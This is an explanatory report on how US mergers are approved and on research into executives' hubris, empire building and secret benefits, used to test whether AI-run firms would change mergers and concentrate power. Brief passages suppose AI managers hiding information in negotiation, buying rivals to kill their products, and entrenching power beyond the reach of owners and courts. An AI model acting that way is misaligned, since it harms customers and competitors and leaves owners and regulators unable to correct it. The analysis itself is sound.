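# AI-run companies, the human motives behind mergers, and the risk of concentrated power

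## How mergers are decided, and the argument about AI control

A merger joins two companies under one control. The two may be near-equals, but more often one company, the acquirer, buys another, the target. Mergers in the United States were worth more than $2.3 trillion in 2025, up 58% from the year before, according to *Takeover Law and Practice* (2026), a guide by Wachtell Lipton, a New York law firm that advises on mergers. The number of deals fell, and the increase in value came from very large ones. Worldwide, 68 deals were worth $10 billion or more, compared with 30 in 2024.

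A small group of people decides each of these deals, mostly in private, and several of them stand to gain or lose personally. An argument about artificial intelligence starts from this fact. Companies have begun to hand management work to AI agents, which use tools to plan and carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. An AI-run firm is a company whose management decisions come mainly from such agents, whoever owns it. An AI manager would draw no salary and have no career to build, so it might have less reason to pursue a merger. It might also be able to run a larger company than any human could, and answer to fewer people.

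### From first contact to a price

In August 2024 Mars, the privately held maker of M&M's, agreed to buy Kellanova, the maker of Pringles, for $83.50 a share in cash, or $35.9 billion including debt (Fortune, 2024). The deal was unusually large but followed the ordinary steps.

Such a merger usually begins with a conversation between two chief executives, or with an investment bank that proposes the deal in the hope of earning a fee. A bidder can also announce its offer publicly at the outset, but most prefer a private approach so that either side can withdraw without embarrassment and rumours do not move the target's share price. If the target is interested, the two companies sign a confidentiality agreement and the target lets the bidder examine its internal records. The bidder often also agrees to a standstill, a promise not to buy the target's shares or publicise a bid without the consent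 of the target's board.

Much can depend on these private terms. When the Canadian company TC Energy was negotiating to buy Columbia Pipeline in 2016, news of the talks leaked. The M&A Lawyer (2025) recounts that Columbia's chief financial officer then told TC Energy that Columbia's board favoured a quick sale. TC Energy cut its offer to $25.50 a share. It reportedly warned that it would announce the end of the talks unless Columbia accepted promptly, a step that the standstill forbade, and Columbia accepted.

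Meanwhile both sides work out what the target is worth. The target's managers prepare financial projections, and bankers turn them into a range of values. The acquirer nearly always has to offer more than the current market value, and the excess is called the takeover premium. Suppose the target's market value before the bid is *M*, the price is *P*, and the combination creates extra value *S*, for example by lowering costs. In a cash deal the target's owners gain *P* − *M*, and the acquirer's owners gain *S* − (*P* − *M*). If *M* is $10 billion and *P* is $13 billion, the premium is 30%, and the acquirer's owners gain only if the merger creates more than $3 billion of new value. *S* is a forecast, and the people who make it often want the deal to happen.

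Their reasons differ. The acquirer's chief executive will run a bigger company, which tends to mean higher pay. The target's chief executive may lose their job, collect a payment their contract promises if control of the company changes, or take a senior post in the combined company. Bankers commonly earn most of their fee only if the deal closes, yet boards rely on them for a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair from a financial point of view. Kellanova's board received two, from Goldman Sachs and Lazard, according to Quartr's *Kellanova (K) Proxy Filing summary*. Conflicts of interest among financial advisers are common enough that Wachtell Lipton gives them their own chapter, with advice on managing and disclosing them.

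### What the board and the shareholders must approve

The law of the company's home state governs the next steps. For most large American companies that state is Delaware.

A Delaware corporation's board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* says each director "shall be a natural person", which excludes other companies and AI systems. Before companies can merge, each one's board must adopt a resolution that approves the merger agreement and declares it advisable. The board cannot delegate this task. Where a merger needs a shareholder vote, even a committee of directors may not approve it in the full board's place. Directors may, however, rely heavily on others. The Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable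 care.

A personal interest in the deal does not disqualify a director or officer. Under § 144 of Delaware's corporation law, courts will generally leave such a transaction alone if disinterested directors approved it knowing the material facts, or if disinterested shareholders approved it in an informed and uncoerced vote. Without either approval, the deal's defenders can still show that its terms were fair. The rules are stricter when a controlling owner, meaning a person or group with enough votes to decide what the company does, takes the company private. That owner needs the approval of both an independent committee and the other shareholders, unless the terms are fair. A 2025 Delaware law widened these protections for insiders and narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders can demand.

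The shareholders vote next. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 251 Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, they must get at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. Approval requires a majority of all outstanding shares that carry a vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The latest amendments took effect on August 1, 2026 and left these rules unchanged, affecting only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

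An acquirer's own shareholders get no vote under § 251 if the acquirer survives the merger, keeps its charter and existing shares unchanged, and issues new shares amounting to no more than 20% of its common stock. An acquirer that pays in cash can usually meet those conditions, so the shareholders who would bear the cost of an excessive premium often have no direct say in whether to pay it. They can instead vote the directors out, which is slower, or sell their shares.

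The main source of information for the target's shareholders is the proxy statement, which the company sends out before the vote. It includes a history of the negotiations under the heading "Background of the Merger". Debevoise's *Practical Tips for Preparing the Background of the Merger Section* (2026) advises companies to check that history against board minutes, bankers' presentations and drafts of the agreement, because plaintiffs' lawyers will look for omissions and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission will compare it with other filings. This disclosure is meant to end the secrecy around a public company's merger, but some facts can stay hidden until after the vote. In the Columbia case, a Delaware court upheld the $25.50 valuation in 2019 but concluded that the proxy statement shareholders had relied on when they voted three years earlier had misstated and omitted material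 facts about how the deal came about.

Shareholders can also partly settle a vote before the meeting. Kellanova's largest shareholders, including the W.K. Kellogg Foundation Trust and Gund family entities, signed agreements to vote for the sale to Mars and against any alternative.

### Merger review

The last approval step is merger review, in which a competition authority examines the planned merger and may go to court to block it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice divide the cases between them. Both companies must file documents and then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. If the agency wants to know more, it issues a "second request" for internal documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and a further waiting period, usually 30 days, has passed.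 The agency either lets the deal through, negotiates changes such as the sale of a business, or sues to block it.

Most small deals never enter this process. The filing threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million (Collins, 2026, *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*), and deals up to $535.5 million are also exempt if the companies are small enough. Nine significant investigations in the first half of 2026 lasted an average of 9.9 months from the announcement of the deal, compared with 11.3 months in 2021 to 2024.

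The agencies ask whether a merger would harm competition, and they start by measuring market concentration. A standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. Four firms with 25% each give an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the HHI rises to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. The legal test does not cover whether the acquirer's chief executive wanted the deal for the wrong reasons. A filing form that took effect in February 2025 did require companies to describe each strategic rationale for a merger. A federal court struck it down a year later because the FTC had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs, and the agencies went back to the older form, which has no such requirement.

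Collins points out that an agency may challenge a merger after it has closed, even one that it reviewed and let pass. Congress set up advance review in 1976 because undoing a completed merger is so much harder than stopping a planned one. Control over merger enforcement has also been changing. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* reports that state attorneys general have begun to challenge more deals on their own, including Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

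### The agency problem

All of these steps involve what economists call the agency problem, the conflict that arises when someone who decides for an owner has interests of their own. Shareholders own a company but cannot run it from day to day, so they hire managers, who know more about the company than they do and spend money that is mostly not their own.

For example, if an acquirer overpays for a target by $1 billion, a chief executive who owns 0.1% of its shares loses $1 million. If running the larger company brings an extra $2 million a year in pay, the executive comes out ahead within the first year, while the other owners lose $999 million. Making a company larger for the manager's benefit at the owners' expense is called empire building. An executive at the target might resist a good offer in order to keep their job, or accept a poor one in return for a side payment, which is a benefit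 that goes to the person deciding on the deal instead of the owners.

Bad mergers can also happen without a conflict of this kind. Under the hubris hypothesis, acquirers overpay because their executives trust their own valuations too much. Such an executive may be loyal to the shareholders and still lose them a lot of money. Many other mergers have ordinary commercial reasons, such as lower costs or a product that the acquirer lacks. Public statements rarely show which explanation applies. A Mars executive said that Kellanova's brands would "significantly expand our snacking platform", which would fit any of the three. Researchers have to measure how far executives' motives show up in the record of actual mergers.

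Boards, shareholder votes, disclosure and lawsuits exist partly to limit the agency problem. Replacing the manager with an AI would be a more radical remedy, and its effect would depend on how much of the manager's role the AI took over.

### Three degrees of AI control

In the mildest form, which is already common, AI advises and humans decide. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 share index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, for planning agendas and for analysis before meetings. At another company, which makes many acquisitions, a director asks an AI system to argue against every deal. Such advice might catch an inflated forecast of *S*, but it doesn't change the executives' pay, ambitions or private conversations.

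A second arrangement puts AI in charge of management, under a human board. AI agents would set prices, allocate budgets, look for acquisition targets and perhaps negotiate with them, while the directors would supervise the system and keep the power to replace it. Delaware law leaves room for much of this, because it lets a board direct the company's management instead of managing the company itself. Human directors would still have to pass a resolution to approve a merger, but their approval would be a weak check if they could not judge a deal that an AI system had found, valued and negotiated, and simply accepted it.

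The furthest step is to make the AI system the legally recognised manager, with authority of its own. Delaware corporate law does not currently allow AI systems to be directors, but Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) describes a law the state is considering that would let AI agents manage companies. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, did not wait for legal agreement before giving a board seat and a vote to an AI system called SKAI. The fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, and Birchall notes that SKAI stays on the board as a pilot. One vote among several human ones is a long way from control, and could make hardly any difference. The legal authority an AI system holds is separate from the amount of work it does, since a system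 with no legal standing could make nearly every decision in a company.

Under all of these arrangements, owners still hold the shares, elect the board if there is one, and choose the AI manager's objective, meaning what it is instructed, scored or trained to achieve.

### The argument in four claims

The case that AI control would transform mergers, and the fear of where that might lead, combine four claims:

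1. Human ambition and secret dealing drive many mergers.
2. AI managers would have neither the ambition nor the secrecy.
3. The number and size of firms would change as a result.
4. Control could gather in a few AI-run firms and become dangerous or permanent.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Executives' ambition might explain a large share of mergers, and AI managers might still behave as if they were ambitious. An owner who scored an AI manager on revenue growth would give it a reason to buy other companies, even if it had no vanity. Lacking a personal motive also doesn't make a manager open, since a negotiator with nothing to gain for itself can still get a better price by hiding what it knows.

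If AI managers were free of both, the number of firms might still hardly change, because cost savings and market power would remain as reasons to merge, and owners could order mergers that their AI managers had not proposed. If market structure did change, it could shift towards many small firms. Even an economy of a few very large AI-run firms need not be permanent, as long as courts could break them up and owners could dismiss their managers. The danger in the last claim is entrenchment, meaning power that rivals, owners, voters and courts can no longer undo. A high HHI alone is not enough to establish entrenchment.

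The last claim could be true even if the first were false. An AI-run firm might grow enormous by winning customers, without buying other companies, so merger review would never begin.

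## Studies of human mergers: how much ambition explains

Hubris and empire building can both lead an executive to pursue a merger that costs shareholders money. Economists gave both ideas their modern form in 1986 and have since tested them using share prices, pay records and the ages of chief executives.

### Overpaying by mistake

Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, started from the fact that a listed company already has a market price. Executives who value the company below that price don't bid, and outsiders don't learn of their estimates. The bids that become public therefore come mostly from executives who guessed high.

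Suppose a target is worth exactly 100 to every possible buyer. Five bidders estimate its value independently. Their estimates are right on average and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 90 and 110. The highest of the five averages about 111.6 and exceeds 100 in 31 cases out of 32. If each bidder offers its full estimate, the winner overpays by 11.6 on average. With ten bidders, the average overpayment is 15.4. An open auction reduces the overpayment because the price stops rising when the second-highest bidder drops out, but with five bidders the winner still pays about 105 on average.

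Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder can avoid it by assuming their own estimate is the highest of the five and deducting 11.6 from it before making an offer. Roll hypothesized that executives fail to make this deduction because they trust their own valuations. They also get little practice, since few make more than a handful of large bids in a career.

An AI manager that left out the correction would overpay by as much as a human would. But five bidders relying on one AI model would tend to make the same error instead of five independent ones.

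In its pure form, the hubris hypothesis holds that mergers create no value and acquirers simply pay too much. This can be tested, because it implies that the acquirer's shareholders lose as much as the target's shareholders gain, leaving the combined value of the two companies unchanged.

### Growing for the manager's benefit

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, described how executives can expand a company at shareholders' expense without making any mistake. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would do best to receive this money, but paying it out leaves managers with less to control and forces them to go back to investors, who will ask questions, the next time they need funds. Managers who keep the cash can expand the company, which brings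 them power, usually raises their pay, and creates new posts into which they can promote their subordinates. Buying another company is one of the faster ways to spend the money.

Jensen's main case was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, which left the oil companies with too much capacity and a great deal of cash. They kept exploring even though, by estimates Jensen cited, a dollar of exploration spending in the early 1980s yielded less than a dollar's worth of oil and gas. They also bought businesses in other industries. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon acquired Vydec, which made office equipment. Jensen ranked such purchases among the least successful of the decade and blamed both bad luck and oil managers' lack of expertise outside oil.

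Mergers within the oil industry went much better. Three of them, including Chevron's purchase of Gulf, brought shareholders combined gains of more than $17 billion, which Jensen attributed to cuts in wasteful spending and surplus capacity. On his theory, a merger can result from the agency problem or help correct it. The oil mergers are also weaker evidence about managers than they first appear, because an industry with too many refineries would probably have consolidated whoever was in charge. Jensen considered free cash flow only one of about a dozen theories of takeovers, all of which he thought had some relevance.

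Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory the cornerstone of modern corporate finance and disputes the claim that Jensen recanted his ideas in the 2000s.

One of Jensen's premises, that managers profit from growth, can be measured directly. Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, found that when a merger left the acquirer's shareholders worse off, the acquirer's chief executive still became wealthier three-quarters of the time. They compared chief executives' wealth a year before and a year after 370 mergers between 1993 and 2000, counting salary, new grants of shares and options, and the value of existing holdings. In the mergers where shareholders lost, the acquirers' share prices trailed the market by roughly 52%, according to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless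 of stock performance* (2007). For most of the chief executives in this group, new grants more than covered the losses on their old shares. Companies with stronger boards were more likely to make their executives bear some of the loss.

In *The Impact of Acquisitions on CEO Pay*, HomRoy studied the large and medium-sized American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1994 to 2010. After allowing for company size, he found that chief executives earned about 3.5% to 4% more following an acquisition, or $173,000 for the median acquirer's chief executive, and that those whose deals reduced shareholders' wealth were not penalized.

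More recent data weaken the case. Bargeron and Denis (2021), in *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes*, extended the record to 2018. From 1993 to 2005, chief executives' pay grew 8.4 percentage points more in years with a sizeable acquisition than in other years, but from 2006 to 2018 the difference was close to zero. They trace the earlier effect to deals in which the acquirer paid entirely in its own shares. Such deals fell from 23% of acquisitions in the first period to 6% in the second, and had made up most of Harford and Li's sample.

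Bargeron and Denis also offer an innocent explanation for the raises. When an acquirer pays in its own shares, the target's shareholders worry that those shares are overpriced. They are somewhat reassured if the acquirer's chief executive takes more pay in the same shares, but the executive will want higher total pay in return for the added risk. Consistent with this, the raises went mainly to executives who previously had little financial stake in the share price, and did not go disproportionately to those with weak boards. So executives were financially rewarded for acquisitions in the 1990s, but the reward may have been smaller since, and it does not prove that they made acquisitions to get it.

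### Identifying overconfident executives

Overconfidence is harder to test for because nobody can directly observe what an executive believes. In *Who makes acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) inferred overconfidence from how chief executives handled their own money.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. An ordinary investor has good reason to wait before using such an option, but chief executives have reason to use theirs early, once the share price is well above the fixed price, because their salary, reputation and most of their savings already depend on the same company. They also cannot sell the option or legally hedge against a fall in the share price. Some still keep their options until the final year. Malmendier and Tate classified a chief executive as overconfident if they did this at least once when the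 share price was at least 40% above the fixed price at the start of that year.

The sample covered 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Wayne Huizenga, who ran the video-rental chain Blockbuster, held options to the end of their term and made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott of the hotel company Marriott never held an option that long and made no acquisitions in fifteen years. Across the sample, overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition in a given year than the others. Investors also liked their deals less. In the three days around an announcement, their companies' shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market, compared with 0.12% for other acquirers.

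Malmendier and Tate considered several other explanations. Good inside information is unlikely to be why executives held their options so late, since on average they would have earned at least as much by exercising a year or more earlier and buying an index fund. A taste for risk does not easily explain why they preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash. Forgetfulness is also unlikely, since more than two-thirds of them had made other trades in their company's shares or options in the two years before the final year. A second measure, based on whether newspapers described the executive as "confident" or "cautious", gave similar results.

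Evidence that executives hold options late also helps to distinguish hubris from empire building. An executive who knows that a deal will hurt the share price should want fewer of the company's shares, and these executives kept more exposure to the share price than they needed. But they may not be typical. In *Do They Walk the Talk?*, Devers, McNamara and colleagues found that acquiring chief executives tend to exercise options and sell shares after announcing a deal, especially if the share price has just risen. That looks more like doubt about the deal than excessive faith in it, although they might also sell to diversify their savings.

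The 65% figure can make overconfidence seem to explain more mergers than it does. Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 108 of their 662 company-years, or 16.3%. The others did so in 343 of 3,249, or 10.6%. If the overconfident group had acquired at the lower rate, it would have had about 70 such years instead of 108, and the total for the whole sample would have been about 413 instead of 451. Overconfidence would therefore explain roughly 8% of the total, even if it caused the entire gap between the two groups.

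Overconfident executives accounted for a much larger share of the losses: about $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that acquirers' shareholders lost around the announcements in the sample. The measure identifies only extreme cases, so milder overconfidence among the other executives could have added to both totals.

### Executives who would rather not sell

Ambition can also prevent mergers. The chief executive of a target company usually loses their job in the deal or soon after, and seldom finds another at a listed company. An executive who planned to stay ten more years gives up much more than one who was about to retire.

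Jenter and Lewellen (2015), in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, used this difference to test whether executives' personal interests affect whether their companies are sold. Americans retire at 65 in unusually large numbers, as much from custom as for money, and the date a chief executive reaches that age has little to do with the company's prospects. Among American listed companies from 1989 to 2007, the yearly chance of being acquired was about 4.4% when the chief executive was just below retirement age and 5.8%, about a third higher, when the chief executive was 64 to 66. The increase was abrupt. It was much smaller at companies with stronger boards and larger shareholders, which suggests that those companies were selling at the right moment regardless of the chief executive's plans.

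Executives close to retirement do not appear to have accepted worse offers. In the published version of Jenter and Lewellen's *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, takeover premiums were no lower for retirement-age chief executives, and if anything slightly higher. The 2011 draft had reported lower premiums for those over 65. Jenter and Lewellen concluded that younger executives were turning down offers their shareholders would have wanted, and that self-interest keeps the number of takeovers below what is best for target shareholders.

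This evidence suggests that an AI system running a potential target, with no job to protect, would sell more readily than a human, which complicates the case for AI managers. If every company sold at the rate seen around retirement age, there would be about a third more sales a year, compared with the 8% that might disappear if overconfident acquirers behaved like the rest. The two figures come from different samples, and some of the retirement-age sales may have happened a few years later anyway. Even so, removing human ambition from both sides of the negotiation could easily increase the number of mergers.

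### The losses of 1998 to 2001

The most expensive mergers on record up to that time came at the end of the 1990s boom. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2004; final version published in 2005), Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz added up the changes in acquirers' market value at deal announcements. Acquirers' shareholders lost $240 billion from 1998 to 2001, or 12 cents per dollar spent, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in the whole of the 1980s. In the 1980s, targets' shareholders gained more than acquirers' shareholders lost, so the mergers created value overall. From 1998 to 2001, the acquirers' losses exceeded the targets' gains by $134 billion.

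A few deals account for these sums, so they are weaker evidence against executives in general than they seem. Moeller and colleagues found that acquirers' shareholders would have gained over the same four years without a small number of very large losses at companies whose shares were extremely highly priced. *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of related work by the same three economists, reports that over about twenty years acquirers lost 5.9 cents per dollar on listed targets but gained on average from buying private companies. Listed targets more often attract several bidders, so this pattern fits the winner's curse, but private owners may also accept less because they have fewer ways to sell.

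A merger announcement can also lower the acquirer's share price for reasons unrelated to the price it is paying. If a company spends $5 billion on a target and its market value drops by $8 billion, overpayment can explain at most $5 billion of the drop, even if the target is worthless. Investors may also have concluded that the acquirer's existing business was worth less than they had thought. Moeller and colleagues thought this probably explained part of the losses they studied.

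Overpriced shares also give an acquirer a motive to merge other than vanity. A company whose shares trade at twice their real worth can use them to buy another company at, in effect, half price. The internet company AOL did something close to this when it bought Time Warner in 2000. It offered a premium of 48%, and its shares fell 17.5% around the announcement. AOL's long-term shareholders still did better than they would have without the deal, because they exchanged inflated shares for part of a solid business.

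Savor and Lu (2009), in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, tested whether this was more than one lucky case. They compared successful bidders that paid in shares with share-paying bidders whose deals had collapsed for outside reasons. A comparison with companies that don't pay in shares would mislead, because the most overpriced companies have the strongest reason to pay that way. The bidders whose deals collapsed did significantly worse afterwards than the successful ones. Both groups' shares were going to fall anyway, but the successful bidders had already used theirs to buy another company.

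*How have M&As Changed?* lists overpayment, overvalued acquirers and payment in shares as features of the same merger wave, which peaked in 2000. Because all three happened at once, the $240 billion can't be cleanly divided among them. An AI manager acting for the acquirer's long-term shareholders would have had as much reason as a human manager to pay with shares while they were overpriced.

### Industry shocks, cheap capital and shared gains

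Mergers come in waves that are concentrated in particular industries. This pattern is hard to explain mainly by executives' character, because executives as a group do not suddenly become vainer in one decade, or in broadcasting more than in steel.

Mitchell and Mulherin (1996), in *The Impact of Industry Shocks on Takeover and Restructuring Activity*, studied 51 American industries in the 1980s. Takeovers clustered in particular industries at particular times, and the most active industries tended to be those that had been through a shock such as deregulation, a jump in energy costs or new foreign competition. After such a shock, the old number and size of companies may no longer make sense, and a merger is often a quicker way to adjust than building or closing plants one at a time.

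Shocks hit different industries in different years, so they do not explain why merger waves occur across the whole economy. Harford (2005), in *What Drives Merger Waves?*, found that a shock led to a wave only when capital was plentiful. Companies in several industries that had been waiting for money could then pursue mergers at the same time. He measured how easily companies could borrow by the gap between the interest rates on business loans and the rate at which banks lend to each other. Once he accounted for the supply of capital, high share prices added little to the explanation.

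Executives' motives still matter during a merger wave. Malmendier and Tate controlled for conditions in each industry in each year and still found that chief executives who were late to exercise their stock options were more acquisitive. Jenter and Lewellen found that during the wave of the late 1990s, the peak in sales of companies shifted from chief executives of retirement age to those slightly younger. They attributed this to better offers, which persuaded some executives to give up a few years of work. This evidence suggests that shocks and cheap capital strongly influence when mergers happen, and that personal motives help determine which companies take part.

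The combined value of the two companies is further evidence against the pure hubris hypothesis. If executives' errors were the only reason for mergers, that value should not rise when a merger is announced. *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford, 2001) examined American mergers from 1973 to 1998 and found that it rose by 1.8% across the whole sample over the three days around the announcement. The target's shares rose by 16% on average and the acquirer's fell by 0.7%. Targets are usually smaller than acquirers, so these percentages cannot simply be added. If the acquirer is worth $10 billion and the target $1 billion, the acquirer's owners lose $70 million and the target's owners gain $160 million, a combined gain of $90 million.

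Such a gain doesn't prove that mergers make companies more efficient. Investors would also bid up the shares if they expected the merged company to face less competition and charge its customers more. Either way, the merger is profitable for the owners as a group, and an AI manager told to seek profit would have the same reason to pursue it.

### Buying a rival to shut it down

The clearest example of a harmful merger without error or vanity comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied whether established companies buy smaller ones in order to abandon the products the smaller companies are developing.

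In an invented example, an established company earns 100 from a drug with no competitor. A start-up is developing a substitute that will cost another 20 to finish. If the substitute reaches the market, each company will earn 40, so the start-up expects a profit of 20 and will continue. If the established company owned both drugs, it would earn 110, only 10 more than now, which does not cover the remaining cost of 20. It would therefore buy the project and drop it. Because it would keep earning 100 instead of 40, it could pay up to 60 for a project worth 20 to the start-up. The owners of both companies would gain, and patients would keep paying the monopoly price.

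Questcor, a drug company, had a monopoly in the United States on a type of hormone treatment used for infantile spasms and other serious conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Questcor of having "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly.

To find out how common this is, Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the acquirer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition in the same way. After an overlapping acquisition, a project was 23.4% less likely to show continued development than after a non-overlapping one. The two groups had developed at the same pace before the acquisitions, which suggests that acquirers weren't buying projects that had already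 begun to fail. The effect was concentrated among acquirers that had the most to lose because they had few competitors and many years left on their patents.

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the acquirers had wanted the start-ups' scientists or technology. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the acquirer, and they did not become more productive there. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the competition authorities, while other deals did not. This clustering is hard to explain unless some companies were trying to avoid merger review.

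"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a potential competitor to shut down its project. The estimate applies to drugs, where researchers can follow each project through its stages of development, and may not hold for industries such as software. The overall harm to society is also uncertain, because the prospect of a sale to a large company may encourage people to found start-ups.

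An AI manager could easily make the calculation behind these deals. If its objective were profit alone, and neither its instructions nor the law stood in the way, it would have the same reason to buy a future rival as Questcor's executives had. It might find more such rivals, since AI agents are good at searching thousands of early projects for distant threats. Industry shocks, cheap capital, overpriced shares and genuine cost savings would also still give it reasons to merge.

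### What the comparisons cannot settle

Researchers can't randomly assign confident and cautious chief executives to companies. Boards choose them, and a board that already wants to expand may choose someone bold. In the early 1980s, under a chief executive who exercised his stock options on time, the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive made no acquisitions that met Malmendier and Tate's criteria. It made four in eleven years under his successor, Reuben Mark, who held some of his options until their final year. Mark's confidence might explain the change, or the directors might have decided on a new strategy and chosen him to carry it out.

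Malmendier and Tate assumed in their predictions that overconfident and other executives end up at different companies at random. They tried to correct for departures from this assumption by comparing chief executives within the same company, which removes influences that stay constant over time, such as industry or a long-standing culture of expansion. The comparison cannot remove the effect of a change of plan that coincides with the arrival of a new chief executive. If boards that intend to acquire tend to hire confident people, the 8% estimated above would be too high, although the option measure also misses mild overconfidence, which could make the estimate too low.

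The evidence from retirement ages is stronger on this point because boards do not choose when their chief executive turns 65. Savor and Lu's comparison of completed and failed deals has a similar advantage. But the retirement evidence concerns target executives, and Savor and Lu's comparison concerns overpriced shares, so neither measures how often ambition leads an acquirer to buy.

Choosing human executives by lottery would show what happens when a cautious person replaces a confident one, but both would still draw a salary, answer to a board and hope to keep the job. An AI manager could differ from both in ways that do not appear in any record of mergers from before AI managers existed.

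## Studies of human mergers: what secrecy does

"Secret dealing" can refer to three practices. Companies keep merger talks confidential while they negotiate, which is legal and normal. Executives sometimes receive personal benefits that their shareholders learn about late or not at all. Some companies arrange a deal so that the competition authorities never review it.

### The private sale

By the time the public hears of a merger, most of the bargaining is over. In *How Are Firms Sold?*, Boone and Mulherin (2007) used the merger histories in regulatory filings to reconstruct this private bargaining for about 400 American companies sold in the 1990s. About half the companies had held an auction among several possible buyers, although the public usually saw only one bidder. The other half had negotiated with a single buyer.

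Boone and Mulherin found that shareholders gained about as much when their company was sold through private one-to-one talks as when it was auctioned. If executives had used private talks to sell cheaply to a favoured buyer, shareholders should have gained less in those deals. But companies choose how to sell themselves, and a board may skip the auction because one buyer is plainly willing to pay the most. Boone and Mulherin adjusted for this statistically, which is less convincing than comparing sales in which the company could not choose the method.

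Bidders also settle the price mostly in private. *Inside the Black Box of Private Merger Negotiations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that bidders revised their offers in only 11% of cases after the bids became public. A shareholder who sees one bidder and one price therefore can't tell whether ten other companies declined to bid or nobody asked them.

### Benefits for the executives who sell

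In December 2007 the head of Hewlett-Packard told Ronald Rittenmeyer, chief executive of the technology company EDS, that he was interested in buying it. About six weeks later, with the talks still secret, Rittenmeyer received options to buy 2 million EDS shares at $18.30 each. The grant was more than ten times as large as any of his regular grants. In May 2008 Hewlett-Packard announced that it would pay $25 a share, which made the options worth $13.4 million. EDS sent its shareholders a history of the talks that did not mention the grant.

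Fich, Cai and Tran (2010), in *Stock Option Grants to Target CEOs during Private Merger Negotiations*, looked for similar cases among 920 bids for American listed companies from 1999 to 2007. They counted an option grant as unscheduled if it fell more than two weeks from the anniversary of an earlier one. More than 13% of the targets gave their chief executive an unscheduled grant during the private talks. The takeover premiums for these companies were about 4.4 percentage points lower, which cost their shareholders about $215 million per deal on average. The chief executives made about $3.5 million each from the options.

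An option can work as a reward for accepting a low price, even though it is worth more when the price is high, because it rewards closing a deal much more than holding out. If Hewlett-Packard had offered a dollar less per share, Rittenmeyer would have lost $2 million of his $13.4 million. If the talks had collapsed and EDS shares had stayed near $18.30, he would have made almost nothing.

Fich and colleagues found that the buyers' shares did about 2 percentage points better at the announcement, which suggests that the lower premiums moved value from the target's shareholders to the buyer's. If these companies had simply been worth less to buyers, the buyers would have paid less but also received less.

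Bids were also nearly 12 percentage points more likely to succeed when the chief executive had received a grant. The overall success rate was 81.8%. Even if the grants caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 14 of the roughly 750 completed mergers, or 2%. Secret grants therefore could not have caused many mergers, though they may have changed who gained from them.

Cash and jobs are more common rewards. *What's In It For Me?* (Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack, 2002; final version 2004) examined 311 completed mergers announced from 1995 to 1997. In 27% of cases, the target's chief executive received a special payment, worth $4.4 million on average. Companies most often described these payments as consulting fees or compensation for a promise not to compete. In 12% of cases, some of which overlapped with the first group, the board increased the chief executive's golden parachute,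 the payment due if control of the company changes. Chief executives who became officers of the acquirer received about $4.7 million less in such negotiated cash, as if they had given it up in exchange for their new jobs.

It is less clear whether shareholders paid for these benefits. Hartzell and colleagues tested seven of them, including bonuses, board seats and posts at the acquirer. Each was associated with a lower premium, but none of the results was statistically significant. Tested together, the seven were significant at the 8% level, short of the usual 5% standard. The link was stronger among chief executives who owned little of their company. They called the question unsettled, partly because they had no data on deals that chief executives had turned down. A payment that persuades a reluctant executive to accept a good offer can leave shareholders better off.

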